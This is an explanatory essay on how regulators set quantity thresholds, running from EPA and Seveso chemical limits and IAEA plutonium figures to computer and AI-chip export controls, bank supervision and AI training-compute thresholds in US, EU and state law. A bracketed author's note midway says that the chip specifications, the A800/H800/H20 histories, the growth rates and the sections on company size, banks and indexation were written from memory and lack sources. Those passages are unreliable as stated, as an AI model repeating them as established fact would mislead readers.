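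EPA's threshold of 10,000 pounds for flammable substances applied to propane, so it covered dealers and many farms and businesses that used large tanks for heating. The dealers argued that fire codes already covered those tanks. In August 1999 Congress barred EPA from regulating flammable substances under this programme when people use them as fuel or retailers hold them for sale as fuel. Propane stayed on the list at 10,000 pounds for other uses, such as making plastics. Congress thus drew the kind of distinction between uses that EPA had thought unworkable, although the intended use of propane doesn't affect how explosive it is.

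On 17 April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser distributor in the town of West, Texas, set off a store of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 260. EPA's programme covered the site because of its ammonia, but ammonium nitrate was not on EPA's list or OSHA's. It did not fit EPA's criteria because it is a solid that does not drift off a site or form a vapour cloud. EPA had also been without a category for explosives since 1998.

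After the explosion, President Obama ordered the agencies to review their rules. In December 2013, OSHA asked the public whether it should add ammonium nitrate to its list and update the rest, but it made no change. EPA strengthened its programme in 2017 and 2024 but left ammonium nitrate off its list both times.

Copying the European thresholds would not have covered the distributor. It had a few dozen tonnes of fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate on the day of the explosion, and the rules that the EU adopted after Toulouse set even the lower-tier threshold for that grade at 1,250 tonnes. Neither the European nor the American thresholds take account of who lives nearby, and there were homes, a school and a nursing home near the site. A threshold low enough to cover a store that size would also cover a great many ordinary farm suppliers, who would be sure to object.

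American politicians have fought much harder over what companies above EPA's thresholds must do than over the thresholds themselves. EPA says that most of the 2017 rule never took effect, that the agency rescinded or modified parts of it in 2019, and that the 2024 rule restored many of its requirements. Some states and industry groups then challenged the 2024 rule in court, according to *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. In March 2025 EPA announced that it was reconsidering the 2024 rule.

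The EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), proposed on 24 February 2026 and still not final in mid-2026, would undo much of it. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) reports that existing facilities would no longer have to study whether they could switch to safer technology. The proposal would also drop the requirement for outside audits after serious accidents. Minovi (2026) works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules. In *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters*, she compares the process to a never-ending game of ping pong and puts the number of regulated facilities at roughly 12,000.

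EPA says it wants to align its programme with OSHA's and remove duplicate requirements. Adam Finkel, a former director of health standards at OSHA, told The New Lede in *As chemical accidents surge, watchdog warns of looming safety rollbacks* that OSHA's requirements are always weaker. The same article reports that accidents with chemical releases rose from 83 in 2021 to 131 in 2025. Companies have had to report these accidents only since 2020, so better reporting may account for part of the rise. The figures also include accidents at sites below EPA's thresholds, so they are weak evidence about the programme itself. The rise has not led to lower thresholds or, so far, to stricter duties.

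A third set of American thresholds lapsed without anyone deciding that they were wrong. From 2007 the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required sites to tell the Department of Homeland Security if they held more than set quantities of any of about 300 chemicals that terrorists might steal or release. Ammonium nitrate was one of them, but the distributor in West had not reported its stock. The department lost its power to enforce the standards when Congress let the law behind them expire on 28 July 2023.

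### Staying below the line

Companies can also respond to a threshold by changing how much of a substance they hold or where they keep it. Under the first Seveso directive, one manufacturer's installations counted together if they were less than about 500 metres apart. The Council of the European Communities justified this by the danger that an accident at one installation might make matters worse at another, but it also stopped manufacturers from avoiding the threshold by splitting a stock between neighbouring buildings, as DOE's rule on separate buildings does. Installations belonging to different companies did not count together under the directive's rule, even on adjoining land.

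Reducing a stock is a more respectable way to get below a threshold, and regulators often welcome it. The Department of Homeland Security said that more than 3,000 sites had removed, reduced or changed their holdings under the anti-terrorism standards. This suggests that thresholds affect what companies store, but the department counted sites that gave up a chemical together with sites that only kept less of it. The count also doesn't show whether the danger moved elsewhere. When a waterworks replaces chlorine gas with bleach, its neighbours no longer face the risk of a toxic cloud, but manufacturers usually make bleach from chlorine, so some of the danger may have moved to where the bleach is made.

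Keeping less of the same chemical on site can also add risk. Suppose a factory uses 200 tonnes of chlorine a year and refills a 20-tonne store 10 times a year. If the owner cuts the store to 9 tonnes, the factory falls below the Seveso lower tier, and the largest possible leak is less than half as big. But the factory now needs more than 22 refills a year, and chlorine can escape each time someone connects a hose. Tanker traffic also increases, and the directive does not cover tankers on public roads. Whether people are safer overall depends on how often chlorine leaks in transit and during refilling compared with storage, and the threshold gives the owner no reason to compare those risks.

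### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that governments are not diverting material into weapons. Since the 1970s it has planned inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

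In the mid-1990s Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that both figures were far too high. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Cochran and Paine calculated that skilled designers could produce an explosion equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT with about 1 kilogram, and they called for an eightfold cut.

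The IAEA has kept its figures. It explains that they should be higher than the amount in a finished bomb because they allow for the material a government would unavoidably lose while converting it and shaping it into a weapon. This reasonably explains the gap between 6 and 8 kilograms for a government copying the Nagasaki design, but it is a much weaker answer to Cochran and Paine, whose main point was that a government might use a better design.

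A lower figure would also be much harder to enforce. A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure its output to within 1 per cent would have an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities at the present figure. If the IAEA cut the figure to 1 kilogram, the same uncertainty would amount to 80 significant quantities. The agency would need more inspectors and better measurements to meet its goal, and its member governments would have to pay for both and admit the extra inspectors to their plants.

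## What happens when the regulated quantity keeps growing?

A tonne of chlorine is as dangerous today as it was in 1987, so the Seveso threshold of 25 tonnes has not become outdated just because time has passed. But some regulated quantities keep growing. Computers get faster, banks get larger as prices rise, and AI developers use more compute for each new generation of models. A fixed threshold for a growing quantity eventually covers cases that legislators never meant to regulate.

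A regulator can respond by raising the threshold, measuring something else, or tying the threshold to an index so that it rises automatically. American officials have tried all three in regulating computer exports, AI chips and banks, and each had drawbacks.

### Raising the limit on fast computers

In the 1990s, American companies needed a government licence to sell fast computers to many countries, because military engineers could use the machines to design submarines, aircraft and weapons. The Department of Commerce measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which engineers calculated from a computer's design instead of timing a real program.

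The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, could buy computers of any speed without a licence. Tier 2, which included South Korea and Poland, could buy computers of up to 10,000 MTOPS. In tier 3, which included China, India and Russia, the limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. The United States continued to deny computers to tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea.

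The bureau justified the 7,000 MTOPS figure with a forecast that computers up to that level would be widely available on world markets within two years. It justified the 10,000 MTOPS figure with its finding that computers at or above that level had many strategic uses. By August 1999 the civilian limit for tier 3 had passed 10,000 MTOPS, and later increases depended mostly on what manufacturers were about to sell.

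| Rule issued | Limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) | Ordinary hardware of the time |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Officials expected machines this fast to be common by 1998 |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | Machines of up to 6,500 MTOPS were widely available |
| March 2000 | 20,000 | Clusters of ordinary computers had reached about 70,000 MTOPS |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | The fastest mass-market processor ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS |
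| January 2001 | 85,000 | The next mass-market processor, due in late 2000, ran at 6,100 MTOPS |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | A server with 32 Intel Itanium processors came close to 190,000 MTOPS |

The limit rose 27-fold in just over six years. In October 2000 the bureau also dropped the separate limit for military buyers (Federal Register, 2000).

Congress had tried to slow this down in 1997, after an American company sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. It passed a law requiring exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries. If an agency objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise the notification level only after sending Congress a report and waiting. The report had to cover whether other countries sold computers of the speeds in question, every military use for them, and the effect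 on national security.

At first, raising the limit involved a wait of about 180 days. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) described computers of 6,500 MTOPS or less as too widely available to control, yet the limit for military buyers had to stay at 2,000 MTOPS until January 2000. In autumn 1999, Apple advertised its new Power Mac G4, an ordinary desktop computer, surrounded by tanks because it was fast enough to come under the export rules.

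The wait later fell to 60 days, but the government was raising the limits so often that the waiting periods overlapped. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), exporters had to notify the government of sales above 12,500 MTOPS until 26 February 2001, then of sales above 28,000 MTOPS until 20 March. From then on, they needed a licence for sales above 85,000 MTOPS and did not have to give notice of sales below that limit.

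Other governments moved more slowly. The United States coordinates its export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries at the time. Its members had agreed in December 2000 to raise their common limit from 6,500 to 28,000 MTOPS, and the Federal Register (2002) shows that Washington put that change into its own rules only in March 2002. In the same month it raised its limit for tier 3 to 190,000. State Department officials warned that acting alone might make it harder to get agreement on other export controls. The common limit caught up later, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) announced a general control level of 190,000 that December. (The Bureau of Export Administration had changed its name in 2002.)

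### What the auditors found

Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), reviewed these increases and found most of the official reasoning weak. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that the government based the limit of 28,000 MTOPS on a forecast that manufacturers would soon be selling eight-processor machines rated just below it, at 26,000 MTOPS.

The president's report hardly dealt with the separate question of whether a computer of 28,000 MTOPS could help someone build a weapon. A study for the Departments of Defense and Commerce had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 needed between 20,000 and 28,000, the range that the latest increase had released for civilian buyers. The president's report covered only 22 applications. It also played down the danger that most countries would use such computers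 for military purposes, although the study behind that claim had concluded that the government lacked the information to assess it.

GAO's more serious objection was that raising or lowering the limit did little to change what a determined buyer could do. Engineers had connected ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, and people in China and India knew how to build such clusters. The American rules judged each computer separately, whereas Seveso makes a site operator add up different stocks. Analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

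When the US raised its export limit for computers to 190,000 MTOPS, the government said that servers with 32 Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, and it named ten companies that would make them. GAO auditors contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was making such a server that May. The government's claim had come from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase. Commerce officials said they had not formally studied foreign suppliers because the industry had made its case informally.

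The 1996 increase also rested on a doubtful forecast that faster machines would soon be on sale everywhere. GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony based on a 1998 report, found that tier 3 countries still could not freely buy anything above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. This weakens the argument that foreign competitors would take any sales American companies were barred from making, but it doesn't quite refute the forecast, since American companies made most of the fast machines. GAO also complained that no law or regulation defined the terms "widely available" and "uncontrollable", which made official claims about them very hard to test.

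GAO's two main criticisms are in tension. In 2000 it argued that clusters had made the limit ineffective, and in 2002 it objected that a higher limit would let countries buy computers they had struggled to build themselves. The State Department answered the second criticism with the first, saying that controlling large computers was no longer useful because countries could link small ones together. However, an October 2001 Defense Department analysis had concluded that a cluster does not match a single large computer. Clusters were also harder to run. Both sides were probably partly right, because some calculations divide easily among many small machines and others require constant communication between processors. A limit in MTOPS did not distinguish between clusters and single large computers.

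### A new unit

In April 2006 the United States stopped using MTOPS, for reasons given in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). MTOPS counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had begun to perform in large quantities for sound and video. Counting them overstated a machine's scientific ability by as much as a factor of two. The formula also undervalued vector computers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers at once. These were specialised and expensive, and the government thought them more important for national security than clusters of ordinary processors.

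The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only high-precision floating-point operations and weights them by the type of processor:

APP = 0.9 × V + 0.3 × N

V is the peak speed of a machine's vector processors and N is the peak speed of its other processors, both in teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second). The bureau set the new limit for the result at 0.75 weighted teraflops, so a vector computer reached it at about 0.83 teraflops and a computer without vector processors at 2.5.

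The bureau based the weights on benchmark tests and called 0.3 a rough approximation. When choosing the limit, it considered what American defence laboratories used and what other countries could build. Chinese clusters of ordinary processors were already on the public list of the world's 500 fastest computers, and the bureau saw little point in restricting speeds that China could reach without American help.

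Changing the unit also relaxed the control. To convert several smaller limits, the bureau found a processor whose old score matched the old limit, calculated that processor's APP and rounded up. This turned 28,000 MTOPS into 0.0055 weighted teraflops. At the same rate, 190,000 MTOPS would have become about 0.04 weighted teraflops, but the actual limit was 0.75, nearly 20 times higher. The comparison is approximate because the two formulas treat groups of processors differently, but it shows how hard it is to track a threshold when its unit changes.

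Staff preparing the change found an exemption limit that had not been updated for years. Licence applications for some military and police buyers went through a special procedure unless the computer was at or below 500 MTOPS. That exemption made sense when general controls began at 260 MTOPS, but since 1998 they had begun at 2,000 MTOPS. The bureau admitted that it had repeatedly overlooked the 500 MTOPS figure while raising the others, and deleted it.

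The new unit lasted much longer than any single limit in the old one, though officials still had to keep raising the limit. According to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, a copy of an official summary, the Wassenaar countries agreed on an increase in December 2009, and the president sent the required report to Congress in February 2011. Further increases followed in 2012 and 2014, and by 2023 the limit was 70 weighted teraflops, about 93 times the 2006 figure. Over that period it doubled roughly every two and a half years, compared with every 15 or 16 months between 1996 and 2002. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report for the new unit still did not fully meet the law's requirements.

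### Chips designed to fit under a limit

In 2022 the United States began to restrict exports of the chips that companies use to train AI. It wrote to Nvidia and AMD in August, then issued a general rule for China on 7 October (Wilson Sonsini, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*, 2022). Exporters needed a licence for a chip if it exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips.

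The rule measured a chip's processing power by multiplying its operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. The limit was 4,800. Nvidia's A100 could perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992. It also met the rule's second limit, exchanging 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips, so it needed a licence.

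Within weeks Nvidia had a version for China called the A800. It had the same processing power, but Nvidia had cut the connection speed to 400 gigabytes per second. Only chips that reached both limits needed a licence, so the A800 did not. In 2023 Nvidia did the same with its newer H100 and called the result the H800. These chips were slower at tasks that require many chips to exchange data constantly, but engineers could work around much of the slowdown. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

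In October 2023 the bureau removed the rule's limit on connection speed, so any chip scoring 4,800 or more for processing power needed a licence. It also introduced a second measure, performance density, which is processing power divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could have split one powerful chip into several smaller ones, each below 4,800. A chip scoring at least 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more.

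| Nvidia chip | Connection speed (gigabytes per second) | Processing power | Performance density | Licence under 2022 rule? | Licence under 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | about 15,800 | 19 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | about 15,800 | 19 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No | No |

The bureau also required exporters to notify the government before exporting certain chips just below the new limits, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Mondaq, a legal news service, called this a "gray zone" for chips that met the wording of the rule but went against its purpose.

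Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, avoided even the notification band, which began at a processing power of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2 or more. The H20 scored 2,368 with a density of 2.9. It was much weaker for training, but it had very fast memory, which matters a lot for running a finished model. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, because of its memory and connection speeds. The government had removed connection speed from the general rule only 18 months earlier. That summer it agreed to license sales.

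By January 2026, the control had come to depend partly on case-by-case conditions. For certain chips going to China, a Bureau of Industry and Security rule (2026) requires exporters to show that production will not take factory capacity away from American customers and that the buyer has adequate security. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips to verify their performance.

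Changing the metric closed the gap that Nvidia had used, and the H20 was a far less powerful training chip than the H800. But the revision came a year after the first rule, and until then Chinese companies could legally buy chips with as much processing power as the restricted ones but slower connections. A company that knows the exact limits can design a product to fit just below them, and a regulator needs time to notice and respond.

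[Author's note, to be removed once the sources are in place. The supplied pages do not cover the sale to a Russian laboratory, the Apple advertisement, the APP limit of 70 and the growth rates derived from it, the chip specifications and numerical limits, the histories of the A800, H800 and H20, or anything below on company size, banks and indexation. I wrote those from memory, and they need primary sources before publication. I left out the bank indexing of 2025 and 2026 because I had no source to check it against.]

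### Staying small

Companies can also limit their own size to stay below a threshold. Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms between 1995 and 2007. They found more firms just below 50 employees, and fewer above, than expected from the usual smooth decline in the number of firms as size increases. They estimated that the laws affected firms like a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

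Some of that avoidance may have come from firms under-reporting their staff. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues later found much less bunching in payroll records than in the figures firms declared themselves.

### The 50-billion-dollar bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter supervision on American banks with at least $50 billion in assets, a threshold Congress did not index. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked senators to raise it, arguing that banks like his posed no systemic risk. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards to banks above $100 billion. The Federal Reserve then chose fairly light rules for most banks between those two figures.

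Silicon Valley Bank's parent company tripled in size between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. The bank put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew 42 billion dollars, and regulators closed the bank the next day. It had about 209 billion dollars in assets, about four times the old threshold but still below the new one. The government then protected all its depositors under an exception for systemic risk.

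The Federal Reserve's review, led by Michael Barr, blamed the bank's managers first, but also the Fed's own supervisors and the looser rules. It estimated that under the earlier liquidity rules the bank would have been about 9 per cent short of the required liquid assets in December 2022. The bank would then have had to raise more cash or shrink months before the run.

Defenders of the 2018 law replied that supervisors already knew about many of the bank's problems and had failed to make it fix them. The old stress tests would probably not have helped either, because their scenarios in those years mostly assumed falling interest rates. And no ordinary liquidity rule prepares a bank to lose about a quarter of its deposits in a day. The old threshold would have brought earlier and closer scrutiny, but whether that would have saved the bank is much less certain.

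### Letting the number rise by itself

If Congress had tied the $50 billion threshold to consumer prices in 2010, it would have reached about $58 billion in 2018 and $69 billion by March 2023, still far below Silicon Valley Bank's assets. Inflation therefore justified only a small part of the increase to $250 billion, and the rest was a decision to supervise fewer banks closely.

American merger law uses indexation. Companies must notify the government before large mergers, and in 2000 Congress set the basic threshold at $50 million and tied it to the size of the economy. By 2025 it had risen to $126.4 million without another vote. Companies have to look up a new figure each year, and indexation doesn't correct the original figure if it was wrong.

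The index also has to grow at about the same rate as the regulated quantity. American consumer prices rose about 16 per cent between January 1996 and March 2002. If the computer export limit of 7,000 MTOPS had been tied to those prices, it would have risen to only about 8,100, while a single mass-market processor already ran at 6,100.

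## Which laws use compute thresholds, and where did their numbers come from?

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the US government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Less than six weeks later, negotiators for the European Union agreed on a threshold of 10^25. All the later measures in the table use 10^26, but they differ in which developers they cover and what they require.

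| Measure | Threshold (FLOP) | Who or what it covers | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Companies developing such models | Notify the government, report security measures and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 (2024) | 10^25 | General-purpose models, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Duties apply since August 2025 |
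| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 | Models that also cost over $100 million to train | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Vetoed September 2024 |
| US export rule on model weights (January 2025) | 10^26 | Models whose weights are not public | Obtain an export licence | Abandoned May 2025 |
| California SB 53 (September 2025) | 10^26 | All frontier developers, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety plans and reports, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
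| New York RAISE Act (signed December 2025, amended 2026) | 10^26 | Frontier developers, with the same revenue test as California | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | 10^26 | Developers of frontier models | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Enacted |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and its decree | 10^26 | Systems that also meet criteria set by the science ministry | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents | In force since January 2026 |

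### One power of ten above GPT-4

The executive order did not explain its number. Heim and Koessler say the threshold was designed for future models, and they found that by July 2024 no company had officially reported a model that large. OpenAI has never published the training compute of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, but outside researchers estimate it at about 2 × 10^25. The order's threshold was about five times that. Training compute was growing roughly fourfold a year, so the gap amounted to about 14 months of growth.

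Officials chose a number above the training compute of every known model, so they did not have to decide whether any existing model was dangerous. They also treated the number as provisional, since the order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date.

The order imposed fairly light duties. A company had to report how it protected its model's weights (the parameters that training produces) and share the results of any tests in which experts tried to make the model misbehave. The order did not require companies to run such tests or protect the weights, though Heim and Koessler point out that a company with nothing to report would have looked irresponsible. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025.

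### The lower threshold for biology

For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the order set a threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. Someone might misuse such a model to design a more dangerous virus, and these models need far less compute than a general chatbot. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate of about 100 times less. A hundredth of GPT-4's estimated compute is 2 × 10^23, so the biology threshold was about level with the largest biological models, while the general threshold was well above the largest general models. By July 2024, researchers had estimated that one biological model exceeded the biology threshold.

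Heim and Koessler doubt that compute is a good proxy in biology. There is much less evidence that biological models improve steadily with more compute, and data quality matters more. A threshold as low as 10^23 operations also no longer exempts small developers. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated that reaching the general thresholds would cost about $10 million for 10^25 operations and $104 million for 10^26, including an extra 50% for bugs and failed runs. At the same rate, 10^23 operations would cost about $100,000, which many university laboratories could afford. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 have no separate threshold for biology.

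### One power of ten below GPT-4

The EU's threshold came out of a dispute over whether to regulate general-purpose models at all. France and Germany opposed rules that they said would handicap local companies, according to Fortune (2023), which named France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha. The European Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, wanted firm criteria. In November 2023 they drafted four criteria for deciding which models were "high-impact", each with its own threshold, according to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*.

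The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that the deal kept the codes of conduct that Paris, Berlin and Rome had called for, but only to help developers comply with binding rules. Training compute would determine which models those stricter rules covered. Germany's AI industry association, KI Bundesverband, had objected to a compute threshold, partly because developers were moving towards smaller models. KI Bundesverband (2023) complained that negotiators had tightened the criterion in the final round, which presumably means they lowered the number.

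Commission officials said little about why they had settled on 10^25. At a press conference after the deal, they said they had chosen the criterion to include important generative models, but they did not say which existing models it covered. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* reports them as saying that companies were "best placed to make this assessment" and that nobody had written the rules with particular companies in mind. Soon afterwards, the Commission said on a question-and-answer page that the threshold captured GPT-4 and probably Gemini, which Google had announced on the day the final talks began.

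The simplest explanation is that both governments chose their thresholds with GPT-4 in mind. The American threshold, 10^26, is the first power of ten above GPT-4's estimated training compute, and the European threshold, 10^25, is the first below it. The Americans wanted to be told about the next generation of models, while the Europeans wanted to impose duties on the current one. The European threshold was also higher than the compute used for any model that Mistral or Aleph Alpha was known to have trained at the time. That must have made it easier for France and Germany to accept, though it doesn't prove that they asked for it.

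The number drew opposite criticisms. Philipp Hacker, a German law professor, thought it was too high. On the day of the deal, he wrote that only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it (Hacker, 2023). Verdict reported experts as saying that GPT-4 was the only one. Three months later, Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected, since many had already spent over $10 million on a training run. Both turned out to be right, Hacker about the models of 2023 and Clark about later ones. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

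In the final text, the underlying test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Exceeding 10^25 only creates a presumption that it does. A developer above the threshold may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its impact is equivalent. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* says the number is meant to single out the most advanced models, but gives no calculation for it.

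European guidelines from July 2025 use a second number, 10^23, to decide which models count as general-purpose in the first place. This one is easier to retrace. The preamble to the AI Act treats a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general-purpose, and Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025) explains that 10^23 is roughly the compute such a model takes. The usual formula gives the amount of data this implies:

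10^23 / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens

That is about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3 405B. The American biology threshold is also 10^23, but the two are unrelated.

### What a calculation from harm would need

The US Department of Energy set its radiation thresholds by working backwards from an accident. To set a compute threshold the same way, a legislature would first have to choose a harm. California chose one in SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model could do this by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, for example.

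The legislature would then need to know how much training compute a model needs before it can give that help, how likely someone with the intention and the equipment would be to use it, and how many people the resulting weapon would kill. Nobody has reliable figures for any of these. DOE had far better data, and a single assumption could still change its threshold fiftyfold. SB 53 includes no calculation connecting its 50 casualties to its 10^26 operations.

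In this respect the AI thresholds are closer to EPA's thresholds for toxic chemicals, whose scale also came from industrial practice, starting with the size of a drum. But EPA had first ranked the chemicals by danger, whereas the people who chose 10^25 and 10^26 had only a few models to go by and had to rely on outsiders' estimates of the compute used to train them. The AI thresholds' reference point has also dated, since GPT-4 stopped being a leading model long ago, while drums are still the size they were in 1994.

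### California's veto

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. According to AGORA's archived copy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, based on average cloud prices when training began. Clark estimated that 10^26 operations cost $104 million that year, so the two tests gave nearly the same result.

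If the price of computation halved, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $52 million, and a developer could use almost twice as much compute before reaching the bill's $100 million cost threshold. The bill also raised that threshold each year with inflation. The effective compute threshold would therefore have risen as computation got cheaper, whether or not the models just above 10^26 operations had become any safer.

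SB 1047 also covered developers who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have set new compute thresholds, and the old ones would have stayed in force until it did.

The duties were much heavier than those in Biden's order. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. If a model caused harm, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the compute used to train it, or 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

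Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes, he argued that size was the wrong test. Smaller, specialised models might become as dangerous as large ones or more so, he wrote, and regulating only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether it was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He added that the bill was not based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

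Wiener replied that Newsom was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said leading AI researchers had helped write it, and that it was absurd to suggest it had no basis in evidence. But both of Newsom's complaints can be true, because any crude proxy errs in both directions. Newsom was also right that nobody had derived the bill's compute threshold from evidence of danger.

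His main argument is weaker. If small models can be dangerous, that is a reason to regulate some of them as well as the large ones. A threshold low enough to cover every dangerous small model would also have imposed the law's duties on the start-ups and universities whose innovation he wanted to protect. A legislature can separately regulate how people use a model. The European Commission explains that the AI Act's rules for AI systems depend on the context of use, while its rules for general-purpose models apply whatever the use.

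### The same number, with lighter duties

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which uses 10^26 again but imposes very different duties. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish what they are doing about catastrophic risks, and it sets no standard that a model must meet before release. This fits the principle that a cruder proxy should trigger lighter duties.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

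A developer becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

Legislators originally set the revenue test at $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says they raised it, among other changes, in response to the bill's opponents. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered, but the final version only has a state department advise the legislature each year.

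Both tiers of the Seveso directive depend on the quantity of the dangerous substance, whereas SB 53's upper tier also depends on the company's revenue, as a proxy for whether it can afford the paperwork. A start-up that raises billions of dollars from investors and trains a very large model before it has revenue would have only the basic duties.

The legislature's findings answer Newsom's veto better than Wiener did at the time. The legislature wrote that the law should follow the frontier of AI research and avoid burdening smaller companies behind it. It conceded that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". It thus treated Newsom's point about small models as a matter of timing. But if he was right, the 10^26 threshold will not show when that additional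 legislation is needed.

New York and Illinois followed California. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a cost test of $100 million, much like the one in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amended law uses California's revenue test. Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

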